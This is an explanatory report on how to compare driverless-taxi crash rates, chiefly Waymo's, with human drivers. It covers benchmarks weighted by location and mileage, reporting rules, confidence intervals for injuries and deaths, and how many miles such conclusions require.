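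### What IIHS, consumers and carmakers asked for

IIHS wants NHTSA to make the file usable without all this work. Researchers, it told the agency, should be able to download the latest data, run a program and see usable results. Its main requests were:

- monthly mileage for each company's whole fleet, broken down by location
- one up-to-date record per crash, with identification numbers that stay the same between releases
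- no redaction of entire narratives, and clearer limits on other redactions, such as road names
- a code for the type of damage, and the same crash-type and injury codes that police data use
- the level of automation in use immediately before impact, as well as within the previous 30 seconds
- a label showing whether the crash met the five-day criteria or only the monthly ones, since the five-day criteria are closer to what police record

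It also suggested raising the reporting threshold to match what people report to the police, with a simpler form for less serious incidents if NHTSA still wanted them reported. That would reduce the work for both companies and researchers.

Consumer Reports (2026) supported renewing the order and shared the concern about redactions, arguing that details of a crash on a public road should rarely if ever be confidential. It also objected that carmakers have to report only the crashes they hear about. Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks later from a social media post, although it was collecting data from its cars for other purposes. Consumer Reports wants any company with the technical means to detect crashes to be required to do so. This would help fill the gaps for driver assistance but would probably change little for robotaxi fleets, which their operators already monitor closely.

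The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' association, objected to continuing the order in its current form. It wants NHTSA to drop driver assistance from the order, exempt all automated-vehicle crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in European rules. It argues that companies have to check every crash they hear about, and that driver assistance will soon be in most new cars.

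Dropping the least expensive scrapes would do little harm to comparisons with human drivers, because researchers discard nearly all of them anyway. The shorter window would not affect driverless taxis, which have no human to take over, but a crash involving driver assistance would no longer be reported if the driver had switched the system off six seconds earlier. The association also complains, as does IIHS, that the data lack context because they are not adjusted for miles driven. However, the association's list of changes does not include reporting the miles.

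NHTSA declined to make any of these changes for now. It said that the order was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to its burden, and that investigators could request mileage when they needed it. But it promised to consider better ways of presenting the data to the public. Outsiders can remove duplicates and read narratives themselves, so mileage is the hardest of IIHS's requests for them to do without.

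## Making the miles comparable

Even if analysts count crashes the same way for people and machines, the comparison can mislead when the two drove in different conditions. A mile past city bars at two in the morning is far riskier than a mile along a suburban street at noon. Researchers therefore try to estimate how often people would have crashed if they had driven in the same places, on the same kinds of road and at the same hours as the automated fleet.

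### How risk varies from mile to mile

Human crash rates differ greatly between cities. Drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes on surface streets (all public roads except freeways) at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). A national average would overstate the risk in Boston about threefold and understate it in Memphis by a similar factor.

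Freeways are faster than surface streets but safer per mile, because they have no intersections, few pedestrians and usually a barrier between opposing lanes. Across the 50 urban areas in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks*, the fatal crash rate was on average 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. It was 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as on weekdays in the daytime. The type of vehicle matters less. Nationally, passenger vehicles have about 4% more police-reported crashes per mile than all vehicles combined, including heavy trucks and motorcycles.

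These differences can make a fleet look safe or dangerous however well it drives. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) put the human rate on Phoenix's freeways at 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet that drove only on those freeways, exactly as well as people do, would look 64% safer than people if an analyst compared it with Waymo's surface-street benchmark for Phoenix, which is 1.95 per million miles. A fleet that drove exactly like the people around it in San Francisco would look more than three times as dangerous as people if the analyst used the national average for surface streets.

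### Building a local benchmark

Waymo's human benchmarks use a method from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), in which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues analyzed data for 2022. They first chose the counties where driverless taxis already carried the public: Maricopa, which contains Phoenix, San Francisco, and Los Angeles. For each county, they took crashes from the state's police-report file and miles driven from the state highway department.

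Next the researchers kept only passenger vehicles, since driverless taxis are ordinary cars. The crash files usually give the type of vehicle, but the state mileage figures do not, so they used federal estimates of passenger vehicles' share of urban traffic in each state. Then they excluded freeway driving, because the taxis did not yet use freeways for public rides.

The last step was to divide the remaining crashed vehicles by the remaining miles. Each exclusion has to apply to both numbers. In San Francisco, 5,049 passenger vehicles crashed on surface streets over 862 million miles, or 5.86 per million miles. An analyst who removed the freeway crashes but not the freeway miles would divide by 1,932 million and get 2.6, less than half the true rate.

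This table shows how the human rate changes along the way, in crashed vehicles per million miles:

| | United States | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, all roads | 3.29 | 3.91 | 4.24 | 2.63 |
| Passenger vehicles, all roads | 3.43 | 3.93 | 4.39 | 2.81 |
| Passenger vehicles, surface streets | 4.10 | 4.31 | 5.86 | 3.39 |
| Of these, in crashes with a reported injury | 1.21 | 1.24 | 3.98 | 1.54 |
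| Injury crashes, corrected for underreporting | 1.76 | 1.81 | 5.82 | 2.26 |

Removing freeways matters most in San Francisco, where they carried 55% of passenger-vehicle miles but had only 41% of the crashed vehicles.

The table also helps explain why San Francisco's results can differ so much between studies. In San Francisco, 68% of the vehicles in police-reported crashes were in crashes with an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This is probably because California doesn't require police to send the state their reports of crashes without injuries, so many are missing from the state file. Waymo (2025) cited this gap when it stopped showing comparisons of all police-reported crashes on its data page in June 2025, but it still offers them for download.

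### Weighting by where the fleet drives

A county's average human crash rate reflects where its residents drive. Waymo's taxis go where passengers want to go, so they spend more of their time in commercial districts and on routes between dense areas, while people do a larger share of their driving in residential areas. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), whose authors all work at Waymo, adjusts the human rate for this difference.

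They divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, or half a square mile. For each cell they calculate a human crash rate from the locations in police reports and from federal traffic estimates for individual roads. They then average the cells' rates, giving each cell a weight equal to the miles that Waymo drove in it:

adjusted benchmark = Σ (*m*ₛ × *λ*ₛ) ÷ Σ *m*ₛ

Here *m*ₛ is the fleet's mileage in cell *s*, *λ*ₛ is the number of human crashes per human-driven mile in that cell, and Σ means the sum over all cells. The result is the crash rate local drivers would have had if they had spread their driving across the county as Waymo did.

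In a hypothetical city with two districts, people drive 100 million miles downtown and have 800 crashes, a rate of 8 per million miles. In the suburbs they drive 300 million miles and have 600 crashes, a rate of 2. The citywide rate is 1,400 crashes over 400 million miles, or 3.5. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. If it drove as well as people, it would look 86% worse than the city average. A fleet of the same quality that did nine-tenths of its driving in the suburbs would have a rate of 2.6 and look 26% better.

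In 2024, when Waymo had driven 21.9 million driverless miles in the three counties, the adjustment raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers by 38% in San Francisco, 19% in Phoenix and 34% in Los Angeles, but it made almost no difference to the serious-injury rate in Los Angeles.

Chen and colleagues call the benchmark dynamic because it changes with where the fleet drives. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a south-western neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the adjustment at first lowered the human benchmark. As the service spread to the busy north-east of the city, the adjusted benchmark rose above the county average and then levelled off. In Arizona, Waymo's older Chrysler minivans stayed in the suburb of Chandler, where the adjustment changed the rate for police-reported crashes by only 1%. The Jaguars that replaced them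 also served downtown Phoenix, and the adjustment raised their benchmark rate by 14%.

Swiss Re's insurance comparison used a coarser version of the same idea. It weighted human claim rates by the miles Waymo drove in each zip code. But insurers record the zip code where a policyholder lives, and people also crash elsewhere.

### From five cities to one figure

The same formula turns city benchmarks into a single one, with cities in place of cells. These are Waymo's figures for injury crashes through June 2026, with the number of crashes that people would have had over the same distance:

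| | Waymo miles (millions) | Human injury crashes per million miles | Expected human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.12 | 1.95 | 180 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.42 | 6.71 | 553 |
| Los Angeles | 67.10 | 2.49 | 167 |
| Austin | 21.06 | 3.25 | 68 |
| Atlanta | 8.62 | 6.44 | 56 |
| All five | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,024 |

Dividing 1,024 crashes by 271.3 million miles gives the overall benchmark of 3.77 crashes per million miles. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 82% lower. The same rate is about 66% lower than the Phoenix benchmark alone and 90% lower than San Francisco's.

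San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the expected human crashes, so an error in its benchmark would affect the total more than an error anywhere else. But if the true human rate there were half the rate Waymo uses, the overall reduction would still be about 76%.

The overall percentage can also change because the mix of cities changes, even if the cars drive no differently. If Waymo doubled its mileage in Phoenix and Los Angeles and every city's crash rates stayed the same, its overall reduction would fall from 82% to 79%, because more of its miles would be in places where human drivers crash less often. Results for individual cities are therefore a better measure of whether the cars are improving.

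### What remains unmatched

The main comparison on Waymo's data page adjusts for place but not for the time of day. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of time in San Francisco, the only one of their three counties with suitable traffic data, using human miles and crashes from 2016. The last column gives the human injury-crash rate in each period relative to the average for the whole day:

| | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Relative injury-crash rate |
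|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.16 |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.68 |
| 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.99 |
| 3:30 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 1.04 |
| 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.16 |

Multiplying Waymo's share for each period by that period's relative rate and adding the results gives a benchmark about 5% higher than the unadjusted one. But the periods are broad, and the last one mixes people driving home from dinner with people leaving bars.

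In a newer study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used GPS-based traffic data from Inrix to estimate human mileage by hour and day of the week. They found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., at roughly two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times on weekends. According to Waymo, people do 1.5% of their driving in those hours, while its cars do about 6%. If the human crash rate in those hours is four times the average, adjusting for Waymo's extra night driving alone should raise the human benchmark by about 14%. On the data page's figures, that would increase Waymo's reduction from 82% to about 84%.

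Ignoring the time of day probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should, though it would make a company that ran its cars only in the daytime look too good. The study by Scanlon and colleagues matches place and time together, which avoids counting the same risk twice when a district is dangerous mainly because of its nightlife. The reduction in injury crashes was again 82%, over 127 million miles.

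Weather could bias the result the other way. As of 2024, Waymo's cars did not drive in heavy rain, fog or blowing sand above certain thresholds, but the human figures include crashes in all weather. If people crash more often in those conditions, the benchmark is too high for the driving Waymo does. Nobody records how many miles people drive in severe weather, so researchers can't calculate a correction. Chen and colleagues note that such weather is fairly rare in these cities and that earlier studies differ on how much weather affects crashes.

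The cars' choice of route could also affect the comparison. Matching by cell treats all the streets within half a square mile as equally risky. If the software routes cars onto the quieter of two parallel streets, or around the block to avoid a difficult left turn, the benchmark still includes the crashes people have on the harder route. The comparison would then overstate the fleet's driving skill. But if the question is how many crashes people would avoid by taking a driverless taxi, choosing easier streets is part of the benefit, at least if the detours are short.

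Large cells can also make the fleet look worse than it is. They blend dangerous streets with safe ones nearby, which pulls the adjusted human crash rate towards the county average. That is too low for a fleet that concentrates on busy streets. Smaller cells would help, but police reports often give imprecise locations, and the federal road data lack traffic counts for many local streets.

Driverless taxis also travel empty to pickups, whereas a car with a human driver always contains at least one person who can be hurt. Some of the reduction in injuries may therefore come from trips with nobody in the car. Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%, so empty cars probably explain little of the reduction in injuries.

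Finally, the human and fleet data come from different years. States take months or years to publish their crash files, and the files Waymo offered for download in September 2025 still used human data from 2022. The national death rate per mile has fallen since then. If injury crashes have also become less frequent, an old benchmark makes the fleet look somewhat better than it should.

### Freeways

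Waymo now offers commercial rides in driverless cars on freeways, and those miles need a separate human benchmark. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, August 2025) provides one, using 2023 data for Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the three counties between San Francisco and San Jose. It was published before any company offered such rides.

To find the freeway crashes, the researchers first searched the police reports for the names of known freeways. Some roads, such as US Route 101 in San Francisco, are freeways for only part of their length. On those roads, the researchers checked whether the crash was within 400 metres of a stretch that federal maps class as a freeway.

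Human drivers had between 1.7 and 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, depending on the area. A benchmark that mixes the two is therefore too high for freeway driving, which makes a fleet look safer than it is, and too low for surface streets, which makes a fleet look less safe than it is. Freeway rates also vary by place, from 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta.

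Waymo limits its published comparison to surface streets because it has driven too little on freeways for a statistical test. It plans to report the two separately once it has driven enough freeway miles. It does not say whether the 271.3 million miles on its data page include freeway driving. If they do, the surface-street crash rate is a little too low. Suppose a tenth of the miles were on freeways and, in the least favourable case for Waymo, all the injury crashes happened on surface streets. Its rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.74, and the reduction would fall from 82% to about 80%. The error would grow as Waymo drives more on freeways, so it will soon have to separate the two kinds of miles.

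### Whether the weights flatter the company

Waymo's employees designed the spatial adjustment, which takes its weights from Waymo's own mileage. The adjustment usually raises the human crash rate that Waymo has to beat, so a sceptic might reasonably suspect the company of using it to make its cars look safer.

The adjustment seems to add only a few percentage points to Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. Using the plain county rates for 2022, corrected only for underreporting, Waymo's current reduction would be about 88% in San Francisco, 69% in Phoenix and 62% in Los Angeles. With the adjusted benchmarks on Waymo's page, the reductions are 90%, 71% and 65%. The comparison is rough, because the service area has grown since then and the page's benchmarks may not cover exactly the same counties or year.

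The formula also makes it hard for Waymo to get a favorable comparison by choosing where to drive. It lowered the benchmark when the cars drove mainly in the Sunset, and would lower it again if the company moved its fleet to safer streets.

Since October 2024, when it introduced the adjustment, Waymo has published a file that breaks down its driving by cell. The current version lists the human crashes, human miles and Waymo miles in each cell. Anyone can use it to recalculate the benchmarks, merge cells to see whether the result changes, or drop the weights. Older versions remain available, so researchers can see what changed between releases.

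Outsiders can't confirm from the files alone that the mileage is right. Waymo measures it with its own cars, and no public agency publishes an independent count. The crash reports allow a partial check, because Waymo also publishes locations for most of its crashes. A large number of crashes in cells where it reports hardly any driving would look suspicious. An auditor with access to the vehicle logs could determine whether the mileage is right. Still, outsiders can check far more about Waymo's driving than about the driving of its rivals, which don't publish comparable mileage files.

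### Snow, rural roads and new cities

Matching miles makes a comparison fair only for the places where the fleet has driven. None of the five cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so the company's crash record and its human benchmark provide little evidence about driving on snow. The same is true of rural roads. Fatal crash rates in most large urban areas are below the national average, which implies that smaller towns and the countryside are more dangerous. Avoiding crashes there may also require different skills from those a taxi needs at a city intersection.

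Even for an ordinary city, it isn't obvious whether to forecast from Waymo's crash rate or from its percentage reduction relative to human drivers. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies fairly little between its five cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. In a new city where people have 1.76 injury crashes per million miles, the national rate for surface streets, Waymo would have 0.67 if its crash rate carried over, 62% fewer than people. It would have 0.32, or 82% fewer, if its percentage reduction carried over. The first forecast has about twice as many crashes as the second, and both assume that the new streets pose no unfamiliar problems.

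Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues show how a benchmark from another city can mislead analysts. A fleet that had 15 fatal crashes per billion freeway miles in Phoenix would look about as safe as human drivers if it were compared with Atlanta's human crash rate, but its rate would be more than three times the human rate in Phoenix.

Insurers have to make such forecasts anyway, because they must set a price before a company starts driving in a new city. Jang, whose other work sorts crash narratives with a language model, proposes a method in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It builds on a standard insurance technique called credibility weighting, which in its simplest form is:

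estimate = *Z* × the city's own crash rate + (1 − *Z*) × the average rate of all cities

The weight *Z* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as a city accumulates evidence. If a city's own record shows 4 crashes per million miles, the average is 6 and *Z* is 0.4, the estimate is 5.2. A city with no record has a *Z* of 0, so the insurer uses the average.

The basic technique is weak because it treats every city as equally relevant to every other. Jang instead gives more weight to data from cities that resemble the new one. Distance is a poor guide to resemblance, since downtown Phoenix may have more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs. The method divides seven cities into 5,239 small cells and describes each by features such as its intersections, population density, land use and past crashes. A small neural network then learns to group cells where people crash at similar rates.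 The model also allows for differences between software versions, because a system trained mostly on Phoenix streets may do worse among San Francisco's denser intersections.

Jang tried the method on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and produced forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver. *Z* ranged from 0.12 to 0.46 across the first four cities, so each city's own record contributed less than half of its estimate. Sharing information between cities worked much better than treating each separately. But Jang calculates that it would take data from about twelve cities to detect whether the learned measure of resemblance improves on simpler ones.

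Waymo serves more than twelve cities, but only five have enough driverless miles to appear in its comparison. More data from warm cities would still leave a forecast for Denver without enough evidence of how the cars handle snow. The model accounts for rain and fog, but its data come from four cities that get hardly any snow.

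## How many miles a conclusion needs

After matching the crashes and the miles, analysts have to rule out chance. The number of miles needed depends on how often human drivers have the type of crash in question and how much less often the fleet does. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are far more than enough to draw a conclusion about injury crashes, enough for serious injuries, and too few for deaths.

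### Crashes as a Poisson count

Statisticians usually model crashes as a Poisson process, in which every mile carries the same small chance of a crash and one crash makes another neither more nor less likely. A fleet with a long-run rate of *λ* crashes per mile that drives *n* miles has *λn* crashes on average. The probability of exactly *k* crashes is:

P(*k*) = e^(−*λn*) × (*λn*)^*k* ÷ *k*!

Here e is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (or 1 if *k* is zero). A fleet that averages four crashes has exactly four crashes only 20% of the time and two or fewer 24% of the time.

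For a fleet with no crashes, the formula shrinks to e^(−*λn*). Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, and an analyst wants 95% confidence that its death rate is below *λ*. A fleet with a rate of *λ* should then have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λn* = 2.996 and *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *λ*

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organization RAND Corporation, does an equivalent calculation for the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles.

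### The view in 2016

That figure is a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%. The margin of error on a count of *x* deaths is about 1.96 ÷ √*x* of the count, so the estimate requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

A modest improvement is just as hard to establish. If a fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing that the fleet was better, because its record might be a little unlucky. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of a test. Raising the power to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5% improvement with the same power takes 215 billion.

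In 2016 these distances looked unachievable. Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling their cars, and recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules that adapt as evidence comes in.

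Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo's total in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 (cited by Jang) to 262.7 million in June 2026. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 18 months, but 11 billion would still take 60 years. Waymo gathers these miles by carrying the public, which happens after release, so Kalra and Paddock's argument about proof before release still holds.

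### Why large differences show up sooner

The other change is that researchers now mostly compare injuries, which are far more common than deaths, and find differences much larger than 20%. For 95% confidence and 80% power, Kalra and Paddock's formula is:

*n* = *λ*ₐ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*λ*ₕ − *λ*ₐ))²

*λ*ₐ is the automated fleet's rate and *λ*ₕ is the human rate. The gap between them is squared, so the required distance falls steeply as the gap widens. Doubling both rates halves the distance. The table gives the required distance for Waymo's human benchmarks for injuries and for the 2013 death rate. The first row uses the formula, and the others use exact Poisson probabilities because the formula gives too short a distance when only a few crashes would be expected over it.

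| True reduction | Crashes people would have over the distance | Miles needed, any injury | Miles needed, serious injury or worse | Miles needed, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 124 | 33 million | 590 million | 11 billion |
| 50% | 19 | 5 million | 93 million | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 6.3 | 1.7 million | 30 million | 580 million |

In the last row, the fleet passes if it has at most two crashes over a distance in which human drivers would average 6.3. Human drivers would pass only 5% of the time. A fleet with 80% fewer crashes would average 1.3 and pass 87% of the time.

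### Three serious crashes

Compared with its human benchmark, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, or "55 fewer", but does not state the two counts beside those figures. The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, so the expected human count is about 58 (55 ÷ 0.9482) and Waymo's is 3. The city figures imply that one of Waymo's crashes was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

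An exact 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the fleet's true average were 8.77 crashes over this distance, the fleet would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.62, the fleet would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 58 gives 1% and 15% of the human rate, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%. Luck alone can't explain a gap that large, but the size of the remaining risk is still very uncertain, since the upper limit is 14 times the lower one.

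Waymo had about 183 crashes that caused injuries of any severity, where human drivers would have had 1,024. The interval around Waymo's count is 157 to 212, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%.

With so few serious crashes, a few new or reclassified cases can change the result. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's copy of Waymo's federal report (*A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). The only crash counted in Phoenix is probably a fatal one in Tempe the previous September, so the Scottsdale crash is probably missing, perhaps because Waymo had not obtained the police report. Including it would make the reduction 93%, with an interval of 82% to 98%.

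At least three more candidates followed in the next four months:

- In July, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. The crash left a woman critically injured, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026).
- In September, The Machine Record shows, an SUV crossed a Los Angeles intersection against the direction of traffic and hit a Waymo head-on. The SUV's driver allegedly suffered serious injuries.
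- In October, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to yield. Two of the car's passengers alleged serious injuries, according to The Machine Record.

Police may grade some of these injuries as less than serious. If all four crashes counted and the fleet kept driving about 15 million miles a month, Waymo would have 7 serious crashes through October, compared with about 71 expected. That would be a 90% reduction, with an interval of 80% to 96%. Waymo would still clearly have fewer serious crashes than expected, even though its count would have more than doubled.

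### Deaths

Driverless cars have been in at least three fatal crashes, all involving Waymo:

- San Francisco, January 2025. The Waymo was stopped with no driver inside, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, another copy of a federal report. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in Highways News' *San Francisco* attributed the collision to another vehicle "traveling at an extreme rate of speed".
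- Tempe, Arizona, September 2025. A Waymo and a motorcycle collided while the Waymo was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian. The federal report on Platform Aeronaut gives the Waymo's speed as 8 miles per hour.
- Dallas, August 2026. An SUV hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour, and he struck its left rear side, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. Police said nobody was at fault.

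According to these accounts, other vehicles played the larger part in the San Francisco and Dallas crashes. But much of the detail comes from Waymo, and a company's crash report doesn't establish who was responsible. The crash comparison doesn't account for fault on either side anyway.

Two of the three fatal crashes happened in the five cities and the period that Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. The exact interval for a count of 2 is 0.24 to 7.22, so the fleet's true rate could be 92% below the human rate or 2.4 times as high. The comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo because it counts deaths for human drivers but vehicles involved in fatal crashes for Waymo. If counting involved vehicles raised the expected number from three to four, the upper limit would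 still be 1.8 times the human rate.

The same method shows how much each death adds to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required of a perfect fleet:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo says it has driven too few miles to test deaths separately. The San Francisco and Tempe crashes are probably two of the three in its "serious injury or worse" category.

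### More human miles hardly help

People have driven billions of miles in Waymo's cities, and it might seem that such a large sample must sharpen the comparison. It doesn't help much, because the smaller sample sets the margin of error. If the fleet has *x* crashes and the human sample has *y*, the relative error in the ratio of their rates is roughly:

√(1/*x* + 1/*y*)

The standard error of the log ratio of the fleet's crash rate to the human rate is approximately √(1/a + 1/b), where a is the number of fleet crashes and b is the number of human crashes. With 3 fleet crashes and 1,000 human ones, it is 0.578. Raising the human count to a million would reduce it only to 0.577, while raising the fleet count to 12 would roughly halve it.

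Waymo illustrates the effect with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human rate. The difference would be statistically significant even if the human data covered only 10 million miles. Adding human miles beyond 100 million hardly changes the confidence interval. Waymo's published intervals for percentage reductions account for chance variation in both the fleet's and the human crash counts, using a method based on the fleet's share of all crashes in the two samples.

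### When the assumptions fail

A Poisson interval covers only chance variation in the number of crashes. It assumes that the fleet's crash rate was constant, but Waymo's total combines many software versions. Recent versions carry the most weight because the fleet has grown. In the four cities with mileage figures for both June 2026 and six months earlier, 35% of all miles through June 2026 were driven in those six months.

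Testing a single software version is much harder. Suppose a release drives 10 million miles before the next one replaces it. At Waymo's average rate, it would have 6.7 injury crashes. A release that was 50% worse would have 10, but one that was no worse would still have 10 or more about one time in seven. Human drivers would have 38 over the same distance, so analysts could tell if the software had become as dangerous as people, but not if it had become moderately worse.

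Crashes in a fleet can also share a cause, because a software flaw, unlike one person's bad habit, can affect thousands of cars on the same day. If Waymo's 183 injury crashes had come in groups of four with a common cause, they would carry about as much information as 46 independent ones. The interval for the reduction would then widen from 79–85% to roughly 76–87%, which is tolerable. The greater danger is a flaw that has not yet caused any crashes, since it would not show up in the record. Waymo drives about half a million miles a day, so an update that added one injury crash per 100,000 miles would cause about five a day, compared with one every three days now.

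Waymo updates its results several times a year, and every update is another chance to find a difference by luck. If a fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers and analysts tested it at ten evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% threshold each time, it would have about a 19% chance of appearing significantly different at least once. Waymo's injury results are so far past the threshold that this hardly matters. It would matter for deaths, where someone could declare success after a period that had few deaths by chance. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and methods in advance and waits until a power calculation indicates that a difference could be detected, which should reduce the temptation to declare success early.

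Readers can also mistake noise for a trend when they compare successive releases. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (eWeek, 2025) reports a 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes at nearly 100 million miles. A later Waymo release gave 92% and "35 fewer", which implies 3 crashes against 38 expected for human drivers. The reduction then rose to 95% only because the expected number of human crashes grew by 20 while Waymo's count stayed at 3. At its earlier rate, Waymo had about a one-in-five chance of driving those additional miles without another serious-injury crash, so the rise does not show that the cars improved.

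The method can also change between looks at the data. In October 2024, Waymo began reviewing cases by hand to identify injury crashes instead of relying directly on the severity field in the federal reports, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reports 34 airbag crashes at 96 million miles, the same number as in Waymo's example at 71.1 million. About 12 more would be expected over the extra distance. The discrepancy is unexplained, but Waymo probably reclassified some crashes, or one of the figures is wrong.

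Finally, analysts often treat the human benchmark as exact, although one year's crashes are only a sample and the human rate changes over time. Kalra and Paddock did so to keep their mileage estimates as low as possible, and warned that it was optimistic. The benchmark may also be biased, which a larger sample would not correct. If Waymo's serious-injury benchmark were twice the true human rate, human drivers would have had 29 such crashes instead of 58, and the reduction would be 90%, with an interval of 70% to 98%. For deaths, the interval already includes the human rate, so even a small bias could change the conclusion.

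### Starting from prior evidence

Bayesian methods are meant to reduce the driving needed by combining the driving record with prior grounds for confidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, describes a Bayesian reworking of Kalra and Paddock's problem. It argues that nobody would develop a self-driving car without abundant precautions, so the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. But it concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

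A simple version for deaths shows why. Suppose a sceptic starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one death in 91 million miles, which is the human rate. Adding Waymo's two deaths in 271 million miles makes three in 362 million, or 0.83 per 100 million. Under the standard Bayesian model for Poisson counts, the sceptic's probability that Waymo has a lower death rate than people rises from 63% to 76%. An optimist who trusts the company's simulations might start with the equivalent of two deaths in 909 million miles, a fifth of the human rate. The optimist is 99.95% sure that Waymo's rate is lower before seeing the record and 99.9% sure afterwards. That confidence comes almost entirely from the simulations, so a critic should examine those first.

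Jang applies the approach to changing software. The insurance model allows for a jump in risk at each release, with one adjustment for the city, one for the software version and one for the combination of the two. The estimate for a new version therefore uses evidence from older ones without assuming the same crash rate. With a common default assumption about how much cities and versions might differ, the forecasts for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude. Jang assumed smaller differences to get usable forecasts, so their precision comes partly from judgement.

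### Near misses and simulated crashes

Another way to get more data is to count near misses, which are far more common than crashes. Researchers usually define them by hard braking or swerving, or by the time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds.

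In the 100-Car study, a forerunner of SHRP2, Virginia Tech researchers put cameras and sensors in about 100 cars and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Because near-crashes were 11 times as common, an analyst needs about an eleventh of the miles to measure their rate equally well. Drivers who had more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes, which supports using near-crashes as a stand-in for crashes. But most of the crashes were minor, so the study is weak evidence that near-crashes predict serious injuries.

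The relationship between near misses and injuries is even harder to carry over from people to machines. A computer that reacts quickly may pass safely through gaps that would be dangerous for a person, and it may also brake hard for a shadow. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark, so a conversion rate from human near misses to human injuries would probably be wrong for Waymo. Counting the fleet's own hard braking would also do little to predict crashes like the one in Scottsdale, where a speeding SUV hit a stationary car.

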